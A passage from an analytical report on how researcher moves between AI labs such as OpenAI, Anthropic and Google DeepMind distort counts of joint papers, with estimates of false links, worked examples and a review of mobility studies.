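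If papers are assigned to labs by their authors' 2022 employers, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" seems to link OpenAI with Anthropic, a company founded more than four years after the paper came out. This could badly mislead someone who wanted to know whether the two companies cooperated on safety after the split. The link comes from two pairs, Amodei with Schulman and Olah with Schulman, who worked at different labs in 2016, but those labs were Google and OpenAI. This method would correctly count the paper as joint, but only by accident, and it would name Anthropic instead of Google as one of the labs.

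Under October 2024 affiliations, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" links no labs, because Schulman had joined Amodei and Olah at Anthropic. Dividing the credit equally among authors doesn't help. It gives Anthropic half of the paper, the same share Google had in 2016, and gives OpenAI and Google nothing. Fractional counting limits the error when one author out of ten has moved, but here every author who was at a lab in 2016 had changed employer.

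Five months later, in March 2025, there are again two links, or none, depending on whether Thinking Machines already counted as a lab that developed frontier models. That is a matter of judgement, because it had not yet released a model of its own. If Schulman returned to Anthropic, the two links in the October 2026 row would disappear. If he returned to OpenAI, the false link of 2022 would reappear.

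Google is absent from the later rows because Mané left. If Mané had stayed, every row from 2020 onwards would gain one link for each co-author at another lab, or four extra links in mid-2020 and three at each later date. One of the three in 2022 would be the real link between Mané and Schulman, but all three in October 2024 would be false links between Google and Anthropic.

The totals are 3, 4, 6, 0, 2, 0, 2 and 2. They show no steady trend, so subtracting a fixed share of links for each year since publication would not correct the counts for old papers. Using current employers to count an old paper's links can add false links and remove real ones. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" shows both errors, sometimes on the same date.

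### How the wrong date gets into a count

People rarely mean to attribute a 2016 paper to an author's 2022 employer, but they can do so when they start from a person or a company instead of the title page. In January 2017, for example, Amodei (2017) presented the five problems in *Opportunities for Practical Safety Research in OpenAI Universe*, a set of slides with OpenAI under his name. The slides credit his five co-authors without giving their employers, so a reader who saw only the slides would reasonably assume that this was OpenAI's research. *Timeline of OpenAI* describes the paper as the work of "OpenAI-affiliated researchers" and doesn't mention Google, which led the work. The description is true of Schulman and partly true of Christiano.

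First-author counting is especially unreliable here. Amodei is listed first, so the method assigns the whole paper to Google in June 2016, to OpenAI from that summer until the end of 2020, and to Anthropic after that. It never counts a link between labs, and from the summer of 2016 it also credits the wrong lab.

Counting from the labs' own websites works better for this paper. Google's publications site lists Amodei and colleagues by name, without affiliations, and OpenAI's announcement is still online. Assigning the paper to every lab that presents it as its own research would credit Google and OpenAI, the same labs the title page lists, and later job changes would not affect the result.

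Counting by current employer can also miss contact that was taking place at the date of the count. One of Anthropic's founders recalls in the Coconote transcript that he and Christiano first discussed the idea behind the company's responsible scaling policy in late 2022. The policy ties the development of more capable models to safety tests and security measures. Christiano worked out the concept outside the company, and Anthropic announced its own version within a month or two of his. The table's 2022 row has no link between Christiano and Anthropic, because the Alignment Research Center is not a lab, but it has two links between Anthropic and OpenAI from a paper written six years earlier.

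## How many false joint papers the movement of researchers can produce

Codex looked like a joint paper only because its authors had changed labs. How often this happens depends mainly on how many researchers change labs each year and how long papers take to appear. Published figures on movement are patchy, and nobody seems to have measured how often researchers who move list their new employer on old work. But the available figures and a few assumptions allow a rough estimate, which is high for papers with many authors.

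### How often researchers change labs

The most recent figures come from Zeki Data, a British data company that used public information in August 2026 to analyse 20,900 people in research and advanced-engineering roles at ten companies. Nolan (2026) reports the analysis in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*. Of those who left Google DeepMind in the previous 12 months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. These three rivals took 60% of the leavers, and any of these people with a forthcoming paper could have made it look joint.

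Zeki's figures have several gaps. Nolan points out that public information may undercount the people in these roles. The sample excludes managers, executives and interns, who also sign papers. Dario Amodei was a vice president when he left OpenAI, so a sample like this would have missed him. The article gives destinations only for people who left DeepMind, and it doesn't say how many there were.

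DeepMind's ratio of arrivals to departures fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026. In 2025 the ratio was 3 at Meta, 5.7 at OpenAI and 22 at Anthropic. These ratios do not show how likely a researcher is to leave. A lab of 1,000 people has a ratio of 2 whether it hires 20 and loses 10 or hires 400 and loses 200, but the chance of leaving is 1% in the first case and 20% in the second.

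Growth rates help a little in estimating how many people leave a lab each year. If a lab's headcount grows by a fraction *g* in a year, and it hires *r* people for each one who leaves, then the share of the starting headcount that leaves is *g*/(*r* − 1). Zeki puts annual growth in these roles at roughly 97% for OpenAI and 152% for Anthropic, which implies that about 21% and 7% leave each year. These estimates are rough because the growth rates appear to be averages since 2022 and the hiring ratios cover only 2025. The method is unreliable for DeepMind, where a growth rate of 27% implies that 27% leave each year at the latest ratio but only 2.5% at the 2023 ratio.

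Retention rates are a more direct guide. SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that tracks careers, looked at people whom the labs had hired at least two years earlier. It found that 80% had stayed to the end of their second year at Anthropic, 78% at DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. If people are equally likely to leave in either year, the yearly retention rate is the square root of the two-year rate, so about 11% leave Anthropic each year, 12% DeepMind, 18% OpenAI and 20% Meta.

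SignalFire took its data from LinkedIn profiles, which people write themselves and may not keep up to date. The rates cover all staff, including those who never write papers, and the Meta figure is for the whole company. The rates are also fairly old. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* describes the Anthropic group as people hired between 2021 and early 2023, so the rates are weak evidence about the competition for staff in 2025 and 2026.

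The AlphaFold2 paper provides another check. It describes DeepMind's system for predicting the structure of proteins and lists 29 authors. By Zeki's count, 13 of them have left the company since the paper came out in July 2021, or about 11% a year. Because they left after publication, their moves did not change the affiliations listed on the paper.

Other figures are lower or much higher. SignalFire (2026) gives an attrition rate of about 9% for engineers at 12 large technology companies. At Thinking Machines, 13 of the 42 founding staff (31%) left in little more than a year, according to Realtid's *Hoppade av OpenAI för att starta rival*, a Swedish article that cites Business Insider. But that rate comes from one young company under heavy pressure from richer rivals. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines' founders had spent an average of three to four years at OpenAI, and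 Anthropic's founders between two and four. These figures can't be turned into a departure rate because they cover only people who left, and so exclude anyone who has stayed at OpenAI for, say, eight years.

A departure rate of 10% a year is therefore a cautious assumption for the big labs. If 60% of researchers who leave go to another lab on the counter's list, as at DeepMind, about 6% of authors move between listed labs each year.

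### The chance that one lab's paper looks joint

Suppose ten people at one lab finish a paper, and it appears half a year later. If 6% of authors move to another lab each year, each of the ten has about a 3% chance of having moved by then. If their decisions are independent, the chance that none of them has moved is 0.97 to the tenth power, or about 74%, so the chance that at least one has moved is about 26%. If movers always print their new employer, the paper has the same 26% chance of looking joint.

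The same reasoning works for any number of authors. Let *k* be the number of authors, *h* the number of moves per author per year to another lab on the list, *L* the publication lag in years, and *f* the share of movers who print the new employer. The paper will on average have *k* · *h* · *L* · *f* authors who have moved and say so. When moves are rare and independent, the chance of having no such author is *e* raised to minus that number. The chance *q* that a one-lab paper looks joint is therefore:

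*q* = 1 − exp(−*k* · *h* · *L* · *f*)

Only some of the inputs rest on data.

| Input | Value | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Authors, *k* | 3, 10 or 50 | Chosen as examples; the title page gives the number for a real paper |
| Yearly departure rate | 10% | Assumed; SignalFire's figures imply 11% to 20% |
| Share of leavers who join another listed lab | 60% | Measured by Zeki, for DeepMind only |
| Moves per author per year, *h* | 0.06 | Product of the assumed 10% and the measured 60% |
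| Publication lag, *L* | 0.5 years | Assumed |
| Share of movers who print the new employer, *f* | 1 | Assumed; the highest possible value |

With these values, *q* is about 9% for a paper with three authors, 26% for one with ten and 78% for one with 50. For the Codex paper, which has 58, it is 82%. If the inputs are roughly right, Codex was not unusual. A lab that publishes papers with dozens of authors should expect most of them to look joint unless the movers keep their old affiliation.

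Longer author lists make false joint papers more likely if a paper counts as joint whenever its title page lists a second lab, because each extra author is another chance of error. If each author instead gets an equal share of the credit, about 3% of the credit goes to the wrong lab, whether the paper has three authors or 50. The expected share of author pairs that falsely link two labs is also nearly constant, at about 6%. It is about twice as high because either member of a pair might have moved.

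### How many of the apparent joint papers are false

The effect on a count also depends on how many papers really are joint. Suppose there are 1,000 papers with ten authors each, and people at different labs worked together on 50 of them (5%). The other 950 each came from a single lab, but about 26% of those, or 246 papers, look joint because someone moved. The count is then 296 joint papers, of which 246, or about 83%, are false.

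With *p* as the true share of joint papers, the false share of the apparent joint papers is:

(1 − *p*)*q* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*)

| Authors | One-lab papers that look joint | False share of apparent joint papers, if 5% are truly joint |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9% | 62% |
| 10 | 26% | 83% |
| 50 | 78% | 94% |

The 5% is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. If only 1% of ten-author papers are truly joint, 96% of those that appear joint are false. At 20%, about half are false. "Truly joint" includes former-colleague papers, and the formula leaves out any joint papers that a move has hidden.

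The true share of joint papers can be estimated from the share that look joint, but not with much confidence. If *a* is the share that look joint, the true share is (*a* − *q*)/(1 − *q*). Suppose 30% of ten-author papers look joint. If *q* is 26%, about 5% are truly joint. If *q* is 20%, 12.5% are, and if *q* is 30%, none are. A small error in the estimate of movement can therefore produce a false finding of cooperation or hide real cooperation. A negative result would mean that the assumed *q* was too high.

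### Rising counts without more cooperation

The error changes with the rate of movement, so it can distort the trend in joint papers as well as their level. With the true share of joint papers held at 5%, ten authors per paper and a lag of half a year, about 18% of papers look joint if *h* is 0.03, and about 30% do if *h* doubles to 0.06. The apparent share rises by more than half with no increase in cooperation. If the first figure came from before 2023 and the second from after it, someone might easily credit the rise to the Frontier Model Forum, which several labs founded that year.

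*h* doubles if the share of leavers who go to another listed lab rises from 30% to 60%, even if people leave their jobs no more often. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a change in roughly this direction. It covers moves out of AI jobs in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia from 2010 to 2022. The tenth of firms with the largest inflows received 55.8% of the moves in 2010 and 73.0% in 2022. But that group is much wider than the frontier labs. The ten most central firms in the American network in 2022 included JPMorgan Chase, Walmart and General Motors. The study supports the idea that moves are concentrating on fewer employers, but it doesn't show how much *h* has risen for the labs.

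The group of leading firms also changes. In the same study, an average of 72.6% of the most central tenth of American firms stayed in that tenth from one year to the next. If someone counts joint papers using the same list of labs for ten years, the list will cover a different share of moves at the end than at the beginning, which can by itself create a trend in the count.

The choice of labs also affects the result within a single year. Many of the people who left DeepMind went to Meta, so if the counter doesn't treat Meta as a frontier lab, the 60% falls to 39% and *q* for a ten-author paper drops from 26% to 18%. Adding a company can have the opposite effect. More than 400 former Apple employees now work at OpenAI, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*. Many of them have probably never written a research paper, but Apple might well appear to be one of OpenAI's partners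 if the counter added it to the list.

Slower publication has the same effect as faster movement. Nolan recounts an April 2025 Financial Times report that DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. Six more months would double the assumed lag to a year and raise *q* for ten authors from 26% to 45%. DeepMind wanted to stop competitors from benefiting from its research, but an embargo could make its papers look more like joint work with them, because more authors would have time to move to those companies before publication.

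Increasing the number of authors per paper from ten to 20 also raises *q* to 45%, so a change in how readily labs grant authorship could be mistaken for a change in how much they cooperate.

Comparisons between labs have the same problem. If 60% of the people leaving each lab went to other listed labs, the yearly departure rates from SignalFire's data would make *q* for a ten-author paper about 27% at Anthropic, 30% at DeepMind and 42% at OpenAI. OpenAI would look the most cooperative of the three because it had the highest departure rate.

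The false links would also be concentrated around Anthropic. SignalFire found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to move the other way, and almost 11 times as likely in the case of DeepMind. Most false links between these labs would therefore come from work done at OpenAI or DeepMind by people who later joined Anthropic. Because a network diagram draws such links without a direction, it would place Anthropic at the centre and make it look like the most frequent collaborator, when it had only hired people from the other labs.

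### How well the assumptions hold

The assumption that authors move independently is the least realistic. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* points out that one major departure can set off others. In June 2026 John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, announced that he was leaving DeepMind for Anthropic. Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, who had also worked on AlphaFold, soon followed him there.

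Whole groups also leave to start companies and sometimes come back. Mira Murati took about 20 former OpenAI employees to Thinking Machines, according to Verdict's *AI startups are losing talent; Are defections the de facto?*. Two of the startup's founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, left for OpenAI in January 2026. Within days, Fortune (2026) reported that Lia Guy, another Thinking Machines researcher, was heading there too. A company can also hire a group in a single deal. In May, Bloomberg's *Google Hires Staff From AI Startup Contextual In Licensing Deal* (2026) reported that Google DeepMind had agreed to take more than 20 researchers from the startup Contextual AI.

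When coauthors leave together, the same number of moves affects fewer papers. If movers always leave in threes and all three are on the same ten-author paper, three moves affect one paper instead of three, and *q* falls from 26% to about 10%. The number of false links falls less, from 27 when the three movers are on separate papers to 21 when they are on one paper and all go to the same lab. Group moves also bunch the errors in time. A count could show almost no links between two labs for years and then a burst after one team leaves, which would look like the start of a partnership.

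The value of *f* is probably below 1, because some movers keep their old affiliation. On the three OpenAI papers with known leavers discussed earlier, six authors had left for Anthropic, and four of them, all on the Codex paper, have Anthropic as their printed affiliation. That makes *f* two thirds if each person counts equally, or one third if each paper does. Three papers, picked because they had movers on them, can't settle the value of *f*, but they suggest that one half is at least as plausible as 1. A program that reads notes such as the one on Codex would lower *f* further.

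Some labs might also drop departed colleagues from the author list. There seem to be no data on how often this happens. If labs dropped a quarter of movers, *q* for ten authors would fall from 26% to 20%. The count of joint papers would be more accurate, but only because labs had denied people credit for their work.

Other assumptions could make *q* too low. The formula treats a departure as equally likely in every month. If researchers tend to leave soon after finishing a project, more moves fall in the gap before publication. According to Realtid, companies commonly make new staff wait 12 months for their first shares. That gives staff a reason to leave just after the 12 months are up. Researchers who have written well-known papers also probably get more offers than the average employee in SignalFire's data.

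### Paid non-compete periods

Non-compete clauses bar some researchers from working for a competitor for a set time after they leave, and DeepMind reportedly uses them for some of its staff. Former employees told Business Insider that six months was common for those working on Gemini, Google's main family of AI models, and that senior researchers could face a year. According to TechSpot, some of them receive full pay during this time, an arrangement known as garden leave. Heise's *Google pays AI employees to do nothing for a year* reports that the length of the ban also depends on how long someone has worked there and how important they are to the company. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025) reports that Google defended the terms as standard.

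A paid non-compete delays the false link and may prevent it. If a DeepMind researcher leaves the day after finishing the work and has to wait six months, a paper that comes out within those six months can't truthfully list a rival as her employer. The formula subtracts the non-compete period from the lag, so a six-month lag falls to zero and so does *q*. But if the paper is also under a six-month embargo, the lag starts at a year. Subtracting the non-compete leaves six months, and *q* for ten authors is again 26%.

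TechSpot explains that British courts can enforce noncompete clauses if they are reasonable, while California bans them. A move from DeepMind's London office may therefore take six months longer to show up in a paper's listed affiliations than a move between two labs in San Francisco. Even if researchers in both cities change jobs equally often, the San Francisco labs will appear to write more papers together.

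The table shows how these changes affect the ten-author example, still assuming that 5% of papers are truly joint.

| Change to the example | One-lab papers that look joint | False share of apparent joint papers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 83% |
| OpenAI's departure rate of 18% a year | 42% | 89% |
| Lag of one year | 45% | 90% |
| Meta not on the list of labs | 18% | 77% |
| Half of movers print the new employer | 14% | 73% |
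| Movers leave in threes from the same paper | 10% | 64% |
| Meta left out, half print the new employer and all leave in threes | 3% | 38% |
| Six-month non-compete for every mover | 0% | 0% |

If we leave out Meta, halve *f* and group the movers, *q* falls to about 3%, but more than a third of the apparent joint papers are still false. The example has so few truly joint papers that a few false ones distort the count. If 20% of the papers were truly joint, the same *q* would make only 11% of the apparent ones false.

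## When former colleagues start a new paper together

Recording each author's employer at the right date would remove Codex and the other carried-over papers from a count of joint work, but not former-colleague papers, which people start together after they no longer work at the same lab. If Carla and Ana start one six months after Carla moves to Anthropic, any sensible dating rule assigns it to both labs, although they would probably never have written it if Carla hadn't worked at OpenAI.

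Moves between labs therefore affect even a perfectly dated count. When a lab hires 40 people from a rival, some of them will write papers with their old colleagues. The number of joint papers can then rise for years, even though neither lab has changed its attitude to the other. How far it rises depends on how long working ties last once people have different employers. Researchers have studied this among inventors, physicists and academics in general, but nobody seems to have measured it for AI labs.

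### Citations from the place a researcher left

Much of the evidence comes from citations. In *Gone but not forgotten*, Agrawal, Cockburn and McHale (2006) used patent citations to estimate that about 50% more knowledge flows back to a place an inventor has left than if the inventor had never lived there. A large part of the effect came through institutions, which they attribute to personal relationships formed while working at the same one rather than to companies' systems for managing knowledge. The effect was nearly twice as large between fields as within them, perhaps because people in the inventor's own field would have heard of the work anyway.

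*Should auld acquaintance be forgot* (2012) applies similar reasoning to companies. An employee who changes firms takes her skills to the new one, but she and her former colleagues can still share knowledge with each other. If only skills matter, the firm she left should lose by her move, but if contacts matter, it should also gain some knowledge from her new employer. So OpenAI and Anthropic might each learn something from the other through Carla.

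Other evidence suggests that companies lose touch more easily than academics do. In *The Diffusion of Scientific Knowledge across Time and Space*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Sampat (2012) studied a sample of 9,483 elite academic life scientists. After a scientist moved, articles from the old location cited the mover's earlier articles about as often as before, while citations from the new location rose markedly. But Azoulay summed up the patent results as "Firms will forget": according to MIT News, new technologies in the old location drew on the mover's work significantly less often after the move.

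The two patent results seem to conflict because they use different comparisons. Suppose a town's inventors would cite someone's work 10 times if she had never lived there, 20 times if she still did, and 15 times after she left. Agrawal and colleagues would compare the 15 with the 10 and report a 50% gain, while Azoulay and colleagues would compare it with the 20 and report a drop.

Ana can cite Carla's papers without speaking to her, but a joint paper takes time from both authors and, at a lab, usually permission too. The medical scientists' cited work also dated from before they moved, so people may just have kept using what they already knew. Both citation studies compare places, and someone who moves from OpenAI to Anthropic may stay in San Francisco, where she can go on having lunch with the same people. That might make her ties last longer than those of a scientist who moved across the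 country.

### How many co-authors remain after a move

*Dynamics of scientific collaboration networks due to academic migrations* (Paraskevopoulos, Boldrini and colleagues, 2021) comes closest to a direct estimate. It uses the publication records of 84,141 researchers who had changed institution at least once to compare each person's co-authors at one institution with those at the next. It leaves out papers with more than 26 authors. The records showed 561,389 moves, but 61% of these came just before or after a stay of less than six months. Some of those stays probably never happened, since an author with two affiliations, or a paper that comes out late, can look like a move. Excluding the moves before or after such short stays left 218,077 moves by 77,713 people.

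On average, 27.9% of a researcher's old co-authors, or about two people, published with her again after she moved. They made up 22.3% of her co-authors at the new institution. In at least 31% of moves, none of the old co-authors published with the researcher again. Researchers whose circle of co-authors grew after the move kept 36.4% of their old co-authors, while those whose circle shrank kept 14.3%. Seniority made less difference. Researchers three to six years into their careers kept 32%, and those with more than 38 years behind them kept 25%.

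The 27.9% probably includes carried-over papers, because Paraskevopoulos and colleagues date a stay at a new institution from the first paper that lists it. Suppose Carla, Ana and Ben had already published one paper under OpenAI's name before their February paper, which came out a month after Carla's move. If she lists Anthropic on the February paper, her stay there starts with that paper, and Ana and Ben count as co-authors she kept, even if the three never work together again. If she lists OpenAI, the paper belongs to her old stay, and they don't count as kept. If she has no other co-authors, she keeps either 100% of them or none, depending on which lab she lists. *The academic wanderer* (2021), a companion study by the same researchers, acknowledges that a change of affiliation always takes time to show up in published papers.

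The estimate also covers every co-author, including people who never worked at the old institution, so it is not quite the rate at which former colleagues keep publishing together. It doesn't show how fast ties fade either, because a co-author counts as kept whether the pair publishes one more paper in the first month or ten more over a decade.

Academics replace their co-authors all the time, and Paraskevopoulos and colleagues do not claim that moving caused the 72% loss of co-authors. *Faculty mobility reallocates research capacity within persistent institutional hierarchies* (2026) compares the same professors before and after a move. The share of their collaborators who were new rose by only about two percentage points after the move, peaking roughly three years later. That share was also slightly raised four years before the move, so some professors may already have been working with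 more new people. The two studies measure turnover differently, but together they suggest that many of the lost co-authors would have been lost without a move.

In *Multiscale impact of researcher mobility*, Petersen (2018) studied the records of 26,170 physicists, using a fixed window of five years before and after each move. He reports that after 11% of moves abroad, the physicist no longer worked with anyone in the country they had left, although the caption to his chart defines the measure in a way that would make the figure 34%. Even at 34%, about two thirds of moves left at least one link to the old country. This is a much looser test than whether someone still writes papers with former colleagues, because any co-author in the country counts.

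None of these studies gives a yearly rate of decay, and none covers AI labs. As a rough guide, if Carla had 20 co-authors at OpenAI and kept the average share, five or six of them would publish with her again, and each would be a correctly dated link between OpenAI and Anthropic. That estimate is probably too high, because the average includes some carried-over papers and because academics rarely need an employer's permission to write with someone elsewhere.

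### A 2025 paper with authors at three labs

*The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 paper by Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, examines how well defences for language models hold up against deliberate attacks. USENIX, an association that runs computing conferences, lists 14 authors on its website. Nasr and Kai Yuanqing Xiao are at OpenAI, Carlini is at Anthropic, and Chawin Sitawarin and three others are at Google DeepMind. Two more are elsewhere in Google, one of them listed under "Google Research, Brain", a name from before the merger with DeepMind. The remaining five work at universities or smaller organisations.

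Carlini joined Google Brain in 2018, after finishing his doctorate. Carlini (2025) announced in *Career Update* on 5 March that he was leaving Google DeepMind and would spend a year at Anthropic. Nasr appears to have worked at Google DeepMind too, though the date of his move to OpenAI is unclear.

The two had written papers together before. ML Anthology's list of Nasr's publications, *Nasr, Milad*, includes two papers with Carlini from the 2025 machine-learning conference ICML. Florian Tramèr of ETH Zurich, who also worked on the October paper, co-wrote both. ICML's deadline was in January, so the three were working together before Carlini announced his move. Nasr also wrote a 2025 paper with Jamie Hayes and Ilia Shumailov, who are also on the October paper.

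Google's researchers in this field were moving to other labs at the time. Christopher Choquette-Choo, a co-author of the second ICML paper, was on Google's Privacy and Security Research team and has since moved to OpenAI, according to *Christopher Choquette Choo*, a profile from the research training programme MATS. When a team breaks up like this, any later paper by its former members can link two or three labs.

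*The Attacker Moves Second* came out in October, seven months after Carlini announced he was leaving. That is close to the half-year lag assumed earlier, so in principle he and Nasr could have done the work at Google. The references make this less likely, because they include work from July and August 2025, so somebody was still writing four or five months after the announcement. It needn't have been Carlini, since people still at OpenAI finished the Codex paper after its Anthropic authors had left. But the Codex paper has a note about where the leavers did their work. The USENIX listing has no such note, though a listing of that kind has little room for one.

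Xiao's inclusion makes it even less likely that the paper is a leftover Google project. Nothing in the author list connects him with Google, so unless he once worked there, at least one person took part while at OpenAI. Carlini also wrote in March that he had several research projects planned for Anthropic and hoped to share them soon.

This is probably a former-colleague paper, but the public record leaves some doubt that only a start date could remove. If the group began in January 2025 and finished in September, only the first part of the work was internal to Google. The label also doesn't fit every pair of authors. Xiao's links with Carlini and with the Google authors may be new. Sitawarin and Carlini may have overlapped at Google only briefly, if at all, but they have an older connection because both have published with David Wagner, a computer scientist at Berkeley.

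The two moves account for more than half of the links between labs, whatever the label. Google counts as one lab in the table. The last column covers the hypothetical case in which Carlini and Nasr both stayed at Google and wrote the same paper with the same people.

| Link | Pairs, as listed | Pairs, if neither had moved |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI–Google | 12 | 8 |
| Anthropic–Google | 6 | 0 |
| OpenAI–Anthropic | 2 | 0 |
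| Total | 20 | 8 |

All eight links that involve Anthropic come from Carlini's change of job. The eight that would remain belong to Xiao. A careful counter would keep all 20, since people at three labs seem to have worked on the paper. But Anthropic's share doesn't represent a new contact with Google, because Carlini had known people there for years.

### Ties from university

Some ties between labs formed before any of the researchers involved had worked at one. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) sets out a research agenda, much as *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* did five years earlier. It covers four areas: how systems cope with unusual events and attacks, how people can monitor them, how to steer them, and how to reduce hazards in their deployment. The title page lists Dan Hendrycks and Jacob Steinhardt at UC Berkeley, Carlini at Google and John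 Schulman at OpenAI. Of the six possible pairs of coauthors, only Carlini and Schulman link two labs.

The two had apparently never shared an employer, which makes this a new-tie paper. But both men took their doctorates at Berkeley, where their two co-authors were working. Steinhardt had also written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with Schulman in 2016. Berkeley seems more likely than Google and OpenAI to have brought the four together.

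Someone counting joint papers could deal with this by treating a shared university like a shared employer. That would catch the 2021 paper, but probably too many others as well. Schulman worked on reinforcement learning and Carlini on security, and they may barely have met as students. So many AI researchers have studied at Berkeley or Stanford that the stricter test might remove nearly all new ties from the data, even those between people who had never spoken before they started work.

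Sometimes a friendship also leads to the shared job, so calling a later paper a former-colleague paper can wrongly imply that the job produced the friendship. *The role of professional networks and institutional prestige* uses the records of 172,000 authors from 1996 to 2020 to study where researchers go on their first move. Co-authorship correlated strongly with the destination, as did ties to the co-authors of a researcher's co-authors. Dario Amodei followed this pattern in 2016, when he published a paper with Schulman while working at Google and joined him at OpenAI within weeks. If the two had written another paper after Amodei left OpenAI, a count based on employment records would have attributed it to their years there, although they had worked together before that.

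### Friendship or permission

Staff at a lab generally can't publish whatever they like, so OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could each have stopped *The Attacker Moves Second*. A lab that lets its staff work with a competitor's has made some kind of decision, even if nobody announced it. Someone sceptical of lab cooperation could overlook these decisions and describe the paper as the work of old friends who happen to have different employers. On this view, the authors probably chose the topic and each other, and if they fell out, the link would disappear without any lab changing its policy.

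Simple arithmetic supports the second view. If each lab approved 80% of the papers its staff wanted to publish, and the labs decided independently, a paper from one lab would have an 80% chance of appearing and a paper from three labs only about 51%. A published joint paper has therefore been approved by more labs than an ordinary one.

But a lab's approval of a paper may not show that its leadership wanted it published. Carlini writes that getting papers approved at Google had become considerably more difficult since he joined, and that he had managed to publish only by being willing to "just force my way through, regardless of what the rules say". If that is accurate, Google DeepMind's name on one of his papers showed that he had been stubborn enough to get it through. He says his colleagues and day-to-day managers supported him in every way they could, but the leadership apparently made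 publishing as hard as it could, or at least harder than he thought reasonable. So it is hard to say whether "the lab" let him publish.

His account has limits as evidence. He was explaining why he had quit, he kept the details of his complaints private, and DeepMind's leaders might describe the same reviews differently. He was also a well-known researcher with other offers. A junior colleague who tried to force a paper through would probably fail, so a junior colleague's published paper would be better evidence of consent. His complaint is about permission to publish at all, and he doesn't say that DeepMind objected to work with people at other labs.

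His comments about Anthropic give the second view more support, up to a point. After more than 20 hours of conversations there, with everyone from founders to junior researchers, he came to believe that the company publishes its safety research because it thinks safety shouldn't be a competitive advantage. It keeps its work on training better models to itself. The October paper fits that policy, but so would a paper that Carlini had written alone, and a company can be willing to publish safety research without planning to do it with Google or OpenAI. He also admits that he got special treatment and doesn't know whether anyone else would get the same assurances.

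Six people at Google signed the October paper seven months after Carlini complained about approvals there. Perhaps the reviewers had no objection to this one, or perhaps his former colleagues had to push for approval as he used to. An outsider can't tell which, and that matters to anyone looking for a trend in the count. Stricter review would make joint papers rarer, and looser review would make them more common, even if researchers talked to their friends at other labs as much as before.

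Carlini wrote in March that no single organisation would be able to work out how to make these systems safe, and that researchers needed to work together and talk about what they were doing. The October paper seems more likely to have come from that conviction, and from colleagues he already knew, than from an agreement between three labs that none of them seems to have announced.

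## Whether mobility distorts the evidence or is part of it

Codex should not be counted as cooperation between OpenAI and Anthropic. But its four Anthropic authors presumably remembered what they had learned at OpenAI, so the paper is good evidence for anyone studying how knowledge moves from one lab to the other.

Whether a move distorts the count therefore depends on what the count is for. People might also use joint papers to study whether labs that cooperate come to work in similar ways. In that case, a move can make it look as if cooperation made the labs more similar when it had no effect, even if every joint paper is genuine.

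### Counting cooperation and counting knowledge

When a researcher starts a paper at one lab and finishes it at another, the labs normally have not decided to work together. Counting the paper as institutional cooperation is therefore a classification error, and removing it loses no evidence of cooperation. The exception would be a paper that the two labs arranged for the researcher to finish in her new job.

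Removing Carla's paper makes the count a worse measure of knowledge spillover. The data would then show no contact between the labs just when Anthropic hired someone who knew which of a year's experiments at OpenAI had failed.

Keeping the paper doesn't measure the flow properly either. Carla's move shows up only because she had a paper on the way. A colleague who moved with her and had nothing to publish might know just as much, but would produce no link. Carla's paper produces two links between the labs, while the four movers on Codex produce 212, or 53 each. It's implausible that each of them took 26 times as much knowledge to Anthropic as Carla did. The links also have no direction, although the knowledge in both cases went from OpenAI to Anthropic. Counting the moves themselves would make more sense.

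### When people bring their habits with them

Strictly, a confounder is a factor that influences both things being compared and so makes them look linked. People often use the word more loosely for anything that distorts a comparison. A false joint paper is a measurement error, which isn't by itself a confounder in the strict sense.

Researcher moves can distort the evidence on how cooperation between labs affects their practices. Suppose OpenAI and another lab run the same safety test before releasing a model, and their researchers also write papers together. Carla may have brought the test with her when she moved from OpenAI to the other lab, because she already knew how to run it, and she may also have kept writing papers with Ana, who is still at OpenAI. Her move would then explain both the shared test and the joint papers, even if the test did not spread through the joint work.

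An invented example with 200 pairs of labs shows how large the resulting error can be. Researchers have moved between the labs in 100 of the pairs. Of these, 80% have joint papers and 60% share a practice. Of the 100 pairs without moves, 20% have joint papers and 20% share the practice. Within each group, pairs with and without joint papers are equally likely to share the practice.

| Pairs of labs | Joint papers and shared practice | Joint papers only | Shared practice only | Neither |
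|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 with moves | 48 | 32 | 12 | 8 |
| 100 without moves | 4 | 16 | 16 | 64 |
| All 200 | 52 | 48 | 28 | 72 |

Among pairs with moves, 60% share the practice whether or not they have joint papers (48 of 80 with joint papers and 12 of 20 without). Among pairs without moves, 20% share it either way. In the bottom row, which combines these groups, 52% of the 100 pairs with joint papers share the practice, against 28% of the 100 pairs without them. This 24-point gap appears because 80 of the 100 pairs with joint papers had moves, compared with only 20 of the others. Someone who saw only the bottom row might wrongly report that joint papers nearly double the chance of a shared practice.

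Better dating of affiliations would not close this gap, since all the joint papers in the example could be former-colleague papers.

Comparing pairs within each group gives the right answer only if the moves came before the papers. Sometimes the papers come first, as when Dario Amodei followed his co-author John Schulman to OpenAI in 2016. Suppose that in the example, too, the papers led to hiring, so that 80% of pairs with joint papers later had a move and 20% of the others did. If the people who moved then spread the practice, every number in the table could stay the same, but the 24 points would be a real effect of the joint papers, which worked entirely through hiring. Comparing within groups would still show no difference, wrongly suggesting that the joint papers had no effect.

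The table alone isn't enough to tell these two explanations apart. A reader would also need to know when people moved, when they began their joint work and when the second lab adopted the practice.

### Patents and the inventors who changed firms

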